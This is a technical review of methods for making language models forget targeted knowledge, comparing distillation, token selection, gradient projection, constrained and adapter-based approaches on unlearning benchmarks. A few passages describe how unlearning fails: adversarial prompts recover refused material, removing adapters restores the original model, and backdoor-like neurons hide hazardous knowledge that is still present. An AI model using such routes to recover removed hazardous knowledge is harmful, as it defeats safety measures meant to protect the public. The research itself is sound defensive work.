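The training instruction for TOFU states only that the question belongs to the forget set and that the model must not answer it. Because the instruction doesn't name an author, the teacher would presumably refuse any question given with it. The student can therefore learn when not to refuse only from the retain questions. The RWKU instruction instead names the person and asks for normal answers to unrelated questions.

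### When the direction of KL matters

Forward KL, which takes the teacher's distribution as its first argument, penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher gives high probability, so the student tends to learn the teacher's full range of refusals. With reverse KL, which RKLD uses, the student can learn just one of them.

The two also differ in how hard they push at the start. With forward KL, the slope for a token's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. With reverse KL it is

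**Pₛ × [ln(Pₛ / Pₜ) − KL(student ‖ teacher)]**

where Pₛ is the student's probability for that token and Pₜ the teacher's. In another invented example, the student is about to begin the true answer and the teacher wants a refusal.

| First token | Student | Teacher | Forward slope | Reverse slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Basil" | 0.980 | 0.01 | +0.970 | +0.110 |
| "He" | 0.019 | 0.04 | −0.021 | −0.099 |
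| "I" (as in "I'm sorry") | 0.001 | 0.95 | −0.949 | −0.011 |

Training moves against the slope. Forward KL shifts the student's probability directly from "Basil" to "I". Reverse KL hardly raises "I", because the slope is multiplied by the student's tiny probability for that word. It mainly raises "He", which may begin the same true answer in other words.

Pang and colleagues tried both directions, with strong and weak teachers, on the task of forgetting 1 per cent of the fictitious authors in TOFU. The table gives the word overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones.

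| Training | Llama-2-7B, forget | Llama-2-7B, retain | Qwen3-8B, forget | Qwen3-8B, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.933 | 0.914 |
| Strong teacher, forward | 0.003 | 0.941 | 0.003 | 0.691 |
| Strong teacher, reverse | 0.003 | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0.676 |
| Weak teacher, forward | 0.039 | 0.973 | 0.003 | 0.647 |
| Weak teacher, reverse | 0.736 | 0.981 | 0.554 | 0.640 |
| First token only, forward | 0.449 | 0.985 | 0.288 | 0.668 |
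| First token only, reverse | 0.917 | 0.984 | 0.270 | 0.677 |

Forward KL divergence is the safer default because it removes nearly all of the forget answers even when the teacher is weak, while reverse KL leaves more than half of the overlap with those answers. When the teacher is strong, the choice between them makes little difference.

The weak teacher with forward KL also did better on Llama than Pang and colleagues acknowledge. It lost less than 1 point of retain overlap, compared with about 4 for the strong teacher, and forgot almost as much. On Qwen, the strong teacher retained more. Both teachers are therefore worth testing before a developer adopts the strong one.

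Training on the first token alone worked poorly here, although Zhong and colleagues found with DUET that training on later tokens added little forgetting and somewhat reduced utility. The TOFU models had trained on these exact answers, which may make it harder to steer them away by training on one token. The two methods also use different losses, and neither paper tests both on the same task.

### What LEAF-OPD costs on TOFU

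The next table shows the Qwen3-8B results in more detail. The main version of LEAF-OPD uses the strong teacher and reverse KL.

| Qwen3-8B | Model Utility | Retain overlap | Forget overlap | Forget Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6346 | 0.9135 | 0.9326 | 0.0068 |
| Retrained reference model | 0.6470 | 0.8965 | 0.3856 | 1.0000 |
| Supervised refusal training | 0.5969 | 0.6666 | 0.6482 | 0.0286 |
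| LEAF-OPD | 0.6422 | 0.6756 | 0.0027 | 0.0971 |
| LEAF-OPD without retain training | 0.0166 | 0.0045 | 0.0028 | 0.5786 |

Model Utility rose slightly even though overlap on retain questions fell by 24 points, so the first column alone doesn't show the loss. Retain overlap is only one of the nine sub-scores in Model Utility, and it started high. If the other eight had stayed the same, the fall would have lowered Model Utility only to about 0.618, so some of them must have improved.

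Pang and colleagues do not count refusals on retain questions, so the 24-point loss could come from over-refusal, wrong answers or correct answers worded differently. The strengthening step isn't the main cause, because the runs with a weak teacher skipped it and lost even more. Every other method that changed Qwen's weights lost at least as much and forgot far less. LEAF-OPD therefore has the best trade-off in this comparison, but a developer should read a sample of retain answers before relying on it.

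LEAF-OPD's score in the forget column reflects refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. Its refusals share almost no words with the true answers, while the retrained model's answers still overlap with them by 0.3856.

Its Forget Quality of 0.0971 still passes the usual threshold of 0.05, because that score is calculated from the probabilities of prepared answers, not from the text the model writes. The result is also weak. By the earlier approximation for the p-value, it corresponds to a gap, D, of 11/40, while gradient ascent's score of 0.0541 corresponds to 12/40. The two gaps differ by 1/40, the smallest difference possible with 40 questions.

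Without retain training, Qwen had by far the best Forget Quality, 0.5786, but it could no longer answer anything, and its Model Utility fell to 0.0166. Leaving out retain training did less harm to Llama, which had a Model Utility of 0.6580 but also kept a forget overlap of 0.5143.

On Llama, Model Utility rose from 0.6239 to 0.6892, which looks as if unlearning had improved the model. Pang and colleagues also scored the strengthened teacher before any distillation:

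| Llama-2-7B | Model Utility | Retain overlap | Forget overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6239 | 0.9818 | 0.9851 |
| After the light fine-tuning | 0.6715 | 0.9471 | 0.9323 |
| After distillation | 0.6892 | 0.9382 | 0.0027 |

The light fine-tuning accounts for nearly three-quarters of the gain in utility and about four-fifths of the loss in retain overlap. It is unclear why 20 made-up questions would raise Model Utility. More impressively, distillation produced almost all of the forgetting while lowering retain overlap by less than 1 point.

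Larger forget sets did not damage Llama further. Its retain overlap was 0.9480 after it forgot 5 per cent of the authors and 0.9363 after 10 per cent, and its Model Utility was 0.6726 and 0.6773. With supervised refusal training, retain overlap was 0.6870 and 0.7710 on the same forget sets. Forget Quality after distillation, however, fell to about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁷, which confirms on larger tests that the model does not behave like a retrained one. NPO had a Forget Quality of 0.3281 at 5 per cent, but its Model Utility was only 0.3394.

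### Real people and news articles

For RWKU, Pang and colleagues had another language model write the forget and retain questions. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these questions and measured the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones.

| RWKU questions | Original | LEAF-OPD |
|---|---|---|
| Forget, fill in the blank | 85.6 | 13.1 |
| Forget, direct | 70.3 | 5.9 |
| Forget, adversarial | 74.7 | 29.2 |
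| **Forget, average** | **76.9** | **16.0** |
| Retain, fill in the blank | 93.1 | 79.3 |
| Retain, direct | 82.0 | 75.0 |
| **Retain, average** | **87.6** | **77.1** |

LEAF-OPD did better on both kinds of question than ReRULE, the next best at forgetting. NPO with a KL retain term kept slightly more than LEAF-OPD but forgot much less. Adversarial prompts designed to get around the refusal still recovered a good deal of the material meant to be forgotten.

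The loss on neighbouring people averages 10.5 points and is twice as large for fill-in-the-blank questions as for direct ones. The training data may explain both results. It contained only ordinary questions, and the prompt that generated the retain questions excluded anything connected with the target, so the model was not trained on the harmless questions closest to what it was meant to forget.

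The largest loss was on MUSE-News. Word overlap fell from 58.4 to 5.2 on the text of the forgotten articles and from 63.9 to 25.6 on questions about them, with both final scores below the retrained model's. But overlap on questions about retained news also fell, from 55.2 to 32.5, a loss of about two-fifths, while the retrained model scored 55.0. Pang and colleagues count this as a success because their criterion requires only a retain score above zero, which rules out little besides total collapse. The best rival method that met all three of their criteria scored 31.8 on the retained questions.

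In this experiment, the model was trained only to continue passages, not to answer questions, and the paper suggests this may be why forgetting was weaker on questions. It may also have hurt retention, since the retain training didn't include answering questions either.

LEAF-OPD took 20 minutes on Qwen3-8B. Gradient ascent took 5 minutes, NPO and DPO took 8, supervised refusal training took 9, and the slowest of the other methods timed took 10. Pang and colleagues argue that LEAF-OPD is faster than RULE because it needs one answer per question instead of several. This is plausible, but they give no run time for RULE.

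### Separate instructions for forgetting and retaining

Two methods from October 2026 apply the same idea to models that read both images and text. A single answer from such a model can mix content to forget with content to keep. For example, when asked about a photograph, the model should withhold the person's name but still describe their coat.

*CUSE* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher an instruction for both forget and retain questions. On forget questions, the teacher sees a prepared refusal and must treat it as the only permitted answer. On retain questions, it sees the correct answer and must restate it accurately and completely. The retain instruction is meant to counteract over-refusal directly, whereas LEAF-OPD's retain teacher can only preserve what the model already does.

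CUSE also corrects some tokens more strongly than others. For each token the student writes, CUSE compares the token's log-probability under the original model on the real input and on an input with a different face or name. A large drop suggests that the token depends on the target. Such tokens get up to three times the weight of the rest, and CUSE then rescales the weights to average 1. For example, if one of five tokens depends fully on the target and the others don't, their weights change from 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 to 2.14, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.71.

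Ding and colleagues ran CUSE with fixed answers in place of the student's own on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open image-and-text model. Accuracy on multiple-choice forget questions fell only from 59.2 to 57.0 per cent, whereas full CUSE lowered it to 11.2. Retain accuracy was almost the same in both runs (60.3 and 60.5). This comparison is the most direct evidence that training on the student's own answers matters, and the benefit was far greater for forgetting than for retention. Without the token weights, forget accuracy was 24.0 and retain accuracy 59.7.

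### Masking the target in the teacher's output

The other method, FASD, comes from *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*. The teacher tends to finish an answer that has been started, so FASD deletes the target from the teacher's probabilities. If the name to forget is Jasper Norwood, FASD always sets the probability of "Jasper" to zero, but does the same for "Norwood" only straight after "Jasper", so that the model can still use the word elsewhere. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

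Suppose the student has written "The name is Jasper" and the teacher gives the next word a probability of 0.80 for "Norwood", 0.15 for "sorry" and 0.05 for "Smith". Masking "Norwood" and rescaling the rest raises "sorry" to 0.75 and "Smith" to 0.25. The student no longer learns the true surname, but masking keeps the odds among the remaining words, so a teacher that rated "Smith" above "sorry" would teach a false one. Masking also requires a list of every form of the target, which is easy to write for a name but much harder for a body of hazardous knowledge.

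FASD combines the masked teacher with a penalty on the answer's words and a retain teacher that is given the correct answer. FASD and CUSE were both tested on MLLMU-Bench, which contains invented people with portraits and biographies, as well as questions about real celebrities. The table shows scores before and after unlearning 5 per cent of the invented people, with accuracy for multiple-choice questions and overlap for free-form answers.

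| Method and model | Retain accuracy | Retain overlap | Celebrity accuracy | Forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSE, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60.7 → 60.5 | 0.584 → 0.554 | 40.2 → 39.6 | 59.2 → 11.2 |
| CUSE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.3 → 66.2 | 0.581 → 0.579 | 68.7 → 78.2 | 66.4 → 13.6 |
| FASD, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.3 → 42.2 | 0.497 → 0.476 | 47.1 → 45.6 | 51.7 → 19.2 |
| FASD, Qwen3-VL-4B | 42.2 → 44.0 | 0.545 → 0.582 | 59.9 → 60.8 | 49.2 → 1.7 |
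| FASD, Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.8 → 62.3 | 0.575 → 0.579 | 80.6 → 78.2 | 61.7 → 5.0 |

These losses are much smaller than LEAF-OPD's on Qwen, but both methods train on the retain people and show the teacher the correct answers about them, so the retain scores may overstate how well the methods preserve performance. The celebrity questions are a fairer test because they were not used in training. Scores on those questions change by anywhere from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of almost 10, which Ding and colleagues do not explain. The two LLaVA models start from very different scores, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

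Ding and colleagues also tested CUSE on a benchmark of copyrighted visual concepts. The benchmark's score for general ability with images fell from 78.5 to 78.3 on LLaVA and from 81.3 to 79.0 on Qwen3-VL-4B. They list the method's practical drawbacks as the changed inputs, the instructions written for each task, and the extra computation.

When FASD was applied to the 8B model without the mask, forget accuracy rose from 5.0 to 16.7 per cent and retain accuracy fell from 62.3 to 57.0 per cent. Without retain training, the model refused every retain question, compared with 1.2 per cent under the full method. LEAF-OPD does not report this refusal rate.

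A further test made the 8B model choose one of four options, with no way to refuse. The original model picked the answer it was meant to forget 64 per cent of the time. With only a prompt to say "I don't know", it refused every question in the ordinary test but still chose the right option 43 per cent of the time when forced. FASD reduced this to 16 per cent, or 28 per cent when averaged over different orders of the options, which is close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Without the penalty on the answer's words, the distilled student still refused well but chose correctly half the time, so distilling refusals alone had left much of the knowledge in the weights.

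## Limiting the update to protect other abilities

A retain term opposes the forget loss, and the two can cancel out. For example, gradient ascent with a KL term caused almost no forgetting on WMDP. A developer can also restrict the unlearning update so that it does less damage to other abilities. The restriction can apply to the words that the loss penalises, each training step, the objective, the directions in which weights may move, or the finished model. Most of these restrictions can be combined with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO.

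### Penalising only the words that carry the target

One of the answers to be forgotten in the TOFU benchmark is "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait." Only "Kuwait City, Kuwait" needs to be forgotten, but an ordinary forget loss also penalises "was born in", which the model needs for every other biography. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues propose Targeted Information Forgetting, which separates the unwanted words from the general ones before training.

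They find the unwanted words in two ways. The first is to ask GPT-4 for a list. The second is to hide one word at a time and have DistilBERT, a small model trained to fill gaps, guess it. They treat the words it guesses correctly as general and the rest as unwanted. In their illustration, the second method also flags the author's name, presumably because no model could guess an invented name.

Finding the right words was not enough. When the task was to forget 5 per cent of TOFU's authors, NPO lowered utility from 0.76 to 0.11. NPO restricted to the unwanted words still lost 74 per cent, which leaves about 0.20. The model got worse at the general words even though the loss no longer penalised them, since the same weights produce both. Zhou and colleagues therefore add ordinary training on the general words, and replace NPO's probabilities with logits:

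**logit preference loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + e^(β × m))**

Here m is the average change in the unwanted words' logits since the start. NPO can make "Kuwait" less probable by raising the logits of other words, which disturbs the rest of the distribution. The new loss falls only if the logit of "Kuwait" falls. In principle, though, lowering every logit equally would also reduce the new loss without changing any probability.

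The full method produced about as much forgetting as NPO while keeping most of the model's utility. When asked for a novel by Evelyn Desmet, an author in the retain set, the model trained with the full method correctly named *Crimson Horizon*, while the NPO model answered "The Last Refuge".

ATWU (alternating token-weighted unlearning), which Yüce and colleagues published in June 2026, uses the retain loss instead of outside labels to choose which tokens to target. The retain loss can guide this choice because suppressing "Kuwait" hardly affects it, while suppressing "was born in" raises it. ATWU gives each token a weight between 0 and 1, computed from the token's internal state by a single learned vector. Every weight starts at ½, and training then alternates between updating the model and updating the vector. Two penalties push the weights towards 0 or 1 and keep their average near a chosen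 budget, because otherwise the method could select every token or none.

The forget loss is also bounded. For a token with probability p and full weight, it is

**p^β × ln p**

The loss is lowest when the token's probability p equals e^(−1/β), which is about 0.14 for a β of 0.5 and 0.007 for a β of 0.2. Training stops lowering the probability once it reaches that value.

The next table gives the percentage by which a judge model's scores fell. The forget columns use the worst result across rewordings of each question, so the paper's "forget quality" is not TOFU's p-value. The TOFU task was to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget 10 per cent of the authors, and the RWKU task was to make Phi-3-Mini forget ten people.

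| Method | TOFU, forget (higher is better) | TOFU, retain (lower is better) | RWKU, forget | RWKU, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 47.6 | 39.1 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 | 6.5 | 51.8 | 29.7 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | – | – |
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 81.4 | 22.7 |

ATWU barely changed MMLU scores on either model, but it lowered the retain score on RWKU by more than a fifth. RMU did well on TOFU because Yüce and colleagues tuned every method carefully, and they note that this result contradicts earlier papers. Each final score comes from a single run.

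A second experiment, on the 1-billion-weight Llama-3.2, separates the choice of tokens from the choice of loss.

| Token weights | Forget loss | Forget | Retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 |
| None | Bounded | 50.0 | 8.5 |
| Reference labels | Bounded | 90.2 | 3.9 |
| Learned | Bounded | 61.9 | 3.4 |
| Learned | ATWU's full version | 84.4 | 6.3 |

Gradient ascent with correct token labels did no better than a bounded loss without labels, so a developer who wants to try token selection should first switch to a bounded loss. The full version of ATWU also puts the learned weight into the exponent, which weakens the unlearning update on tokens that are not clearly ones to forget.

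Token selection takes little extra computation. ATWU adds one vector to train, and Targeted Information Forgetting runs the forget set through an outside model once, though sharing that data may be a privacy problem. Both methods assume that particular words contain the information to be removed. That is reasonable for a name or a birthplace, but a hazardous protocol may consist of ordinary words in a particular order, and neither paper includes tests on WMDP. ATWU also gained less on very small forget sets, which provide little data for training the vector.

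### Removing the conflict between gradients

The gradient of a loss is a list of its slopes, one for each weight, and training moves the weights against it. Multiplying the matching entries of the forget and retain gradients and adding the products gives their *dot product*. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and a small step against the forget gradient will lower the forget loss but raise the retain loss.

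Take a model with two weights, a forget gradient of (3, −1) and a retain gradient of (0, 2). The dot product is 3 × 0 + (−1) × 2 = −2. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move by (−0.3, +0.1), and the retain loss rises by about 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. *Projection* removes the part of the forget gradient that causes this:

**projected gradient = forget gradient − (dot product / squared length of retain gradient) × retain gradient**

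(3, −1) − (−2/4) × (0, 2) = (3, −1) + (0, 1) = (3, 0)

The weights now move by (−0.3, 0), and to a first approximation the retain loss doesn't change. The forget loss falls by about 0.9 instead of 1.0, so the model forgets slightly less.

That approximation holds only for small steps. Suppose the retain loss also includes a term equal to the square of the first weight's change, which has zero slope at the starting point. The projected step moves that weight by 0.3, so the loss rises by 0.3² = 0.09. With a step size of 1, ten times as large, the weight moves by 3 and the loss rises by 9, a hundred times as much.

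Projection also protects only the abilities reflected in the retain gradient. If the loss on an ability outside the retain sample has the gradient (−4, 0), the projected step of (−0.3, 0) raises that loss by about 1.2.

*GRU* applies projection at every step where the gradients conflict. Because a single batch of retain text gives a noisy gradient, GRU uses a moving average over recent batches. It also shortens any update above a set length. In a test of forgetting 5 per cent of TOFU's authors with Llama-2-7B, adding GRU to gradient ascent raised Forget Quality from about 0.00000004 to 0.03, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

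If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, as with (0, −1) and (0, 2), projection leaves no update and unlearning stalls. *GRU* suggests drawing another batch of forget examples when this happens. It also acknowledges that TOFU's retain set, which consists of other invented authors, poorly represents the sciences, the humanities and everything else a model should keep. One variant uses no retain set and instead checks each forget example's update against the other forget examples. After the model had unlearned 10 per cent of the authors, its Model Utility was 0.47 with this variant and 0.29 with NPO, compared with 0.63 before unlearning.

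Projection requires computing the two gradients separately. *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this doubles the main computation in training. For a model with 8 billion weights, a second gradient also takes about 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight.

Their way around this starts from a limit on damage. At each step, the method looks for the update that forgets most while the retain loss rises by no more than ε times the step size. The answer is the forget gradient plus λ times the retain gradient, where

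**λ = (−dot product − ε) / squared length of retain gradient, or zero if that is negative**

In the example, λ is (2 − ε)/4. If ε is 0, λ is 0.5 and the update is (3, 0), the same as projection. If ε is 1, λ is 0.25 and the update is (3, −0.5), which leaves half of the original damage. A positive ε also prevents the stall, because some of the forget gradient remains even when the two gradients are opposed.

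Projection is therefore the same as a retain term whose weight changes at every step, and a developer can adjust that weight without computing two gradients. After each step, the method measures how far the retain loss rose:

**new λ = λ − β × (fall in retain loss / step size + ε)**

Suppose ε is 1, β is 0.1 and the step size is 0.1. If the retain loss rose by 0.2, the bracket is −2 + 1 = −1 and λ goes up by 0.1. If it rose by only 0.05, the bracket is +0.5 and λ goes down by 0.05. Updating λ takes an extra forward pass but no extra gradient. The weakness is that the method raises λ only after the damage has happened. The main experiments used image classifiers and image generators, so the method still needs a proper test on language models.

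*GRU* computes one dot product for the whole model, so agreement between the forget and retain gradients in one layer can hide a conflict in another. In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) first try projection within each module of the network, then propose **SAGO**, which compares the two gradients separately for each weight. SAGO uses the retain gradient where the signs are opposite and the forget gradient elsewhere.

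Suppose the forget gradient is still (3, −1) but the retain gradient is (1, 2). Their dot product is +1, so projection changes nothing, and the two gradients add up to (4, 1). SAGO gives (3, 2) instead, because the gradients have opposite signs on the second weight. The cosine of the angle between the update and the retain gradient, which is 1 when they point the same way, is 0.65 for the sum and 0.87 for SAGO.

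The table shows both techniques on top of NPO and SimNPO, each with a retain term. The RWKU columns measure word overlap.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | RWKU, forget | RWKU, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 59.8 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| NPO | 30.5 | 38.2 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| NPO + projection | 32.9 | 55.4 | 3.0 | 28.4 |
| NPO + SAGO | 30.0 | 56.0 | 5.4 | 41.7 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 26.7 | 9.0 | 44.9 |
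| SimNPO + projection | 28.7 | 56.4 | 13.3 | 53.5 |
| SimNPO + SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 12.9 | 56.9 |

For SimNPO on WMDP's biology material, Xiao and colleagues report that the share of original MMLU performance kept rises from 44.6 per cent to 94.0 with projection and 96.0 with SAGO. (The MMLU score of 56.4 in their table for projection works out nearer to 94.3.) The 44.6 per cent overstates how much ability plain SimNPO preserves, since guessing alone scores 25 on MMLU. If only points above chance are counted, the shares are about 5, 90 and 93 per cent. Nearly all of the gain comes from projection, and SAGO adds one point to the MMLU score.

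SAGO makes a bigger difference close to the target. With NPO, it raised the score on neighbouring people from 28.4 to 41.7, though that is still less than half of the original score. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the trade-off depends mainly on reshaping gradients, not rebalancing losses. The table doesn't fully support this, because each row shows only one balance between the losses, and a larger λ might have recovered some of the same points. SAGO needs both gradients separately, so it needs as much computation as ordinary projection.

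### Replacing λ with a limit on the retain loss

A developer usually knows how much damage is acceptable but not which λ will produce it. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, let the developer state the limit directly. Training minimises the forget loss on condition that

**retain loss ≤ (1 + α) × the original model's retain loss**

If the original loss is 0.50 and α is 0.1, the limit is 0.55. This condition restricts the total rise in loss, whereas implicit gradient surgery restricts the rise at each step.

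The algorithm is *primal–dual*, which means that it updates the weights and λ in turn. After a warm-up with λ fixed, each round takes one ordinary step on forget loss + λ × retain loss, and then sets

**new λ = λ + η × (retain loss − limit), or zero if that is negative**

With λ at 1, η at 2 and the limit at 0.55, a retain loss of 0.75 raises λ to 1.4, and a retain loss of 0.45 lowers it to 0.8. If the loss stays below the limit for long enough, λ reaches zero and training concentrates on forgetting. The method takes about as much compute as gradient difference, since each step needs only one gradient of the combined loss.

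Entesari and colleagues define the forget loss as the squared difference between the highest logit and the average logit. In the earlier owl example, the original logits were 19, 15.4, 13 and 12, which average 14.85, so the loss is 4.15² ≈ 17.2. The loss reaches zero when every token is equally likely, which gives training a fixed end point, but a model in that state writes nonsense. On TOFU, a judge's fluency score for Llama-3.2-3B fell from 9.8 to 7.8 out of 10, mostly because of answers about the forgotten authors.

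When the task was to forget 10 per cent of the fictitious authors in TOFU, Model Utility rose from 0.628 to 0.725 for Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 0.638 to 0.602 for Gemma-7B. The judge's score for retained answers fell for both models, from 9.6 to 9.3 for Llama and from 8.7 to 7.3 for Gemma.

The method did worst on MUSE-News with Llama-2-7B, where word overlap on retained questions fell from 0.555 to 0.397, the lowest of the five methods tested. This is surprising because the method is designed to limit such damage. The reason may be that it limits the average loss on retain examples, which can stay steady while answers to test questions get worse. The loss may also have exceeded the limit, since λ rises only after that happens, and the mathematical guarantee assumes a convexity that neural networks lack. With the larger Llama-2-13B, the score on retained questions rose slightly, from 0.430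 to 0.452.

Forgetting can also be shallow. In Peleg and colleagues' *Challenger* test, many of the facts were still recoverable after unlearning with a method called PDU.

### Changing only what retained text does not use

Gradient projection must check for conflict at every step. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) instead works out once which directions of change are safe. It inserts a small matrix, an *adapter*, after the feed-forward part of several middle layers. Each adapter starts as the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and unlearning adds a change ΔU to it. ΔU is meant to have no effect on the internal states that retain text produces.

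In a simplified example, each state has two numbers. Retain text produces the states (2, 0) and (1, 0), and forget text produces (1, 1).

```
Retain states, as columns:   H = | 2  1 |
                                 | 0  0 |

H × H transposed = | 5  0 |      Projector N = | 0  0 |
                   | 0  0 |                    | 0  1 |

Planned change ΔU = | -1   2 |   ΔU × N = | 0   2 |
                    |  0  -1 |            | 0  -1 |
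```

The diagonal entries of the second matrix, 5 and 0, measure how strongly retain text uses each direction. Retain text never uses the second direction, so N keeps only the part of the update that responds to a state's second number. Without N, ΔU would change the retain state from (2, 0) to (0, 0). Multiplied by N, ΔU leaves that state unchanged but still moves the forget state from (1, 1) to (3, 0).

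The set of unused directions is called the *null space*. In a real model, each direction is a mixture of many numbers, and processing retain text uses every direction at least slightly. The method therefore counts a direction as unused if its measured use falls below a threshold, which makes the protection approximate. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 on a small model caused almost no extra forgetting but lowered Model Utility from 0.520 to 0.504.

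In the same example, the method would fail if forget text produced the state (1, 0), because no permitted change could affect that state. It only works if the target knowledge uses some directions that retained knowledge doesn't, and the more the two overlap, the less the method can remove.

The method needs modest memory and computing time. For a model with 4,096 numbers per state, the central matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 regardless of how much retain text is used, and the final change to the adapter is calculated with a formula instead of a training run. On the small model, the whole procedure was faster than every method compared with it. Most of its running time went into finding the null space and the targets for the forget states.

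On TOFU's 1 per cent task with Llama-2-7B, word overlap fell from 0.952 to 0.456 on forget questions and from 0.982 to 0.911 on retain questions. The method did worse on WMDP, where Zephyr-7B's average accuracy fell from 54.5 to 35.4 per cent, still well above chance, while its MMLU score fell from 60.8 to 48.7. According to the paper, its MMLU evaluation focuses on subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, which may make the loss look larger than in other papers. Even so, losing 12 points is a poor result for a method meant to leave retained knowledge untouched.

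Retain text from Wikipedia probably doesn't cover those subjects well. In the paper's tests with fewer Wikipedia passages, utility held up at first and then fell, while forgetting hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at the forget score would miss the loss. The results also depended on which layers had adapters. Adapters in the first six layers lowered retain overlap to 0.672, while adapters in the last six left forget overlap at 0.655.

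Some answers about authors the model was meant to forget were garbled, such as "I can't reliably the birthplace." The original weights are also unchanged, so anyone who can remove the adapters can recover the original model.

### Repairing the model afterwards

Even a careful update may change the model more than forgetting requires. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) call this excess *recoverable drift* in *Not Every Change Is Necessary* and try to undo it in a separate stage.

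Each target fact first gets a forgetting limit, based on how much more probable the answer is after the target question than after a similar question that lacks the link to the target. If the answer's tokens have an average probability of 0.8 after the target question and 0.1 after the similar one, the ratio is 8. The limit is half the original ratio, so here it is 4. Unlearning has to bring every target fact's ratio below its limit, and the repair may not push any of them back above it.

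The repair trains the model to match the original model's probabilities on retain text. The target is at first an equal mix of the current model's probabilities and the original's, to keep the change in each round small. The method keeps an update only if every fact stays within its limit and the model has moved closer to the original. Otherwise it undoes the update and tries a smaller one.

The next table shows what the repair added for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

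| Stage | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0 | 68.4 |
| After forgetting | 29.2 | 57.9 |
| After repair with limits | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| After repair without limits | 44.6 | 64.8 |

The repair recovered 5.9 of the 10.5 MMLU points lost during unlearning, and WMDP accuracy did not change, so more than half of the measured damage was unnecessary. Without the limits, the model recovered one more MMLU point but also regained about half of what it had forgotten. Ko and colleagues also found that repairing harmless answers brought back harmful ones.

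Chen and colleagues also repaired copies of unlearned models produced by other methods. The forgetting mostly persisted, but the improvement in retention varied with the method.

With projection, a direction that was safe before one edit may not be safe after it. Their forgetting stage calculates a change to the attention layers and then one to the feed-forward layers, which process the attention layers' output. When the method recalculated its approximations between the two changes, it scored 63.8 on MMLU and 29.0 on WMDP, compared with 61.8 and 32.1 when it reused the old ones.

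The repair took 3.7 minutes, compared with 31.8 for the forgetting stage. The whole method needed 42.7 gigabytes of memory, nearly twice as much as NPO, but the finished model runs at normal speed. The main risk is that the repair could restore a fact through a wording nobody checked, because the limits cover only the questions the developer included. Halving the ratio is also a lenient requirement, because an answer can pass while it is still four times as likely as in the comparison.

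### An order to try them in

The papers use different models and forget sets, so the order below follows cost and convenience and is not a ranking of results.

1. **Tune the plain method first.** Try several learning rates and values of λ with a bounded forget loss. Careful tuning made RMU competitive with much newer methods.
2. **Find out where the damage is.** Compare the model's loss on the retain examples used in training with its results on held-out questions. If only the held-out results get worse, the retain sample is missing something, and none of these techniques will protect what it leaves out. Add examples before going on.
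3. **Select tokens** if the target consists of names, dates or other identifiable words. Read the selected words for a few dozen examples before training.
4. **Replace λ with a limit** if the best λ keeps changing between models or forget sets. Check the retain loss at the end, because the algorithm can overshoot.
5. **Add projection** if the retain loss still rises. Apply it within each module, keep the learning rate low, and move to SAGO if questions close to the target are still suffering.
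6. **Repair the result** with forgetting limits in place. This step is short, and it also suits a model that someone else has already unlearned. Afterwards, repeat the forgetting tests with wordings that the limits did not include.
7. **Use null-space adapters** when the change has to be removable or there isn't enough computing power to train the whole model, and only if users cannot get at the weights.

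It helps to add one technique at a time and compare each new model with the previous one at the same level of forgetting, because several of these techniques also weaken forgetting slightly.

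## What deeper removal costs

Unlearning that barely changes a model's answers to ordinary questions may have removed the target precisely or removed very little, and utility scores don't show which. A large drop in those scores doesn't prove removal either, since a model can break down and still keep most of what it was meant to forget.

### Low scores with the answers still inside

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that were supposed to have forgotten the cybersecurity material behind WMDP. Shone and Dunlap did the work in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. According to the news site Infobae, the study covered 23 models and 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy had fallen towards the level of guessing, while general performance had held up.

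Shone and Dunlap then rescored the same questions by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer, instead of having it choose a letter from A to D. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had got right. For those models, a low score on the letter test mostly meant failing to pick the letter of an answer they still ranked first.

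The figure of 14 counts only models above a cut-off of one half, so a model just below it may have kept nearly as much knowledge. A model can also rank the right text first because the other options are implausible, and WMDP has no retrained reference model to show how often that happens. Still, common sense alone would probably not get a model past half of the questions. Infobae adds that the study did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

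The study also suggests why some methods preserve utility so well. The methods with the best standard scores disrupted the model's computation mainly on cybersecurity text. Certain neurons (single units inside a layer) fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on such text than before unlearning, but still responded only weakly to other text. Their output acts as noise that spoils the answer. Ordinary questions rarely activate these neurons, so MMLU scores hardly change. This fits Dang and colleagues' comparison of unlearning to a backdoor attack.

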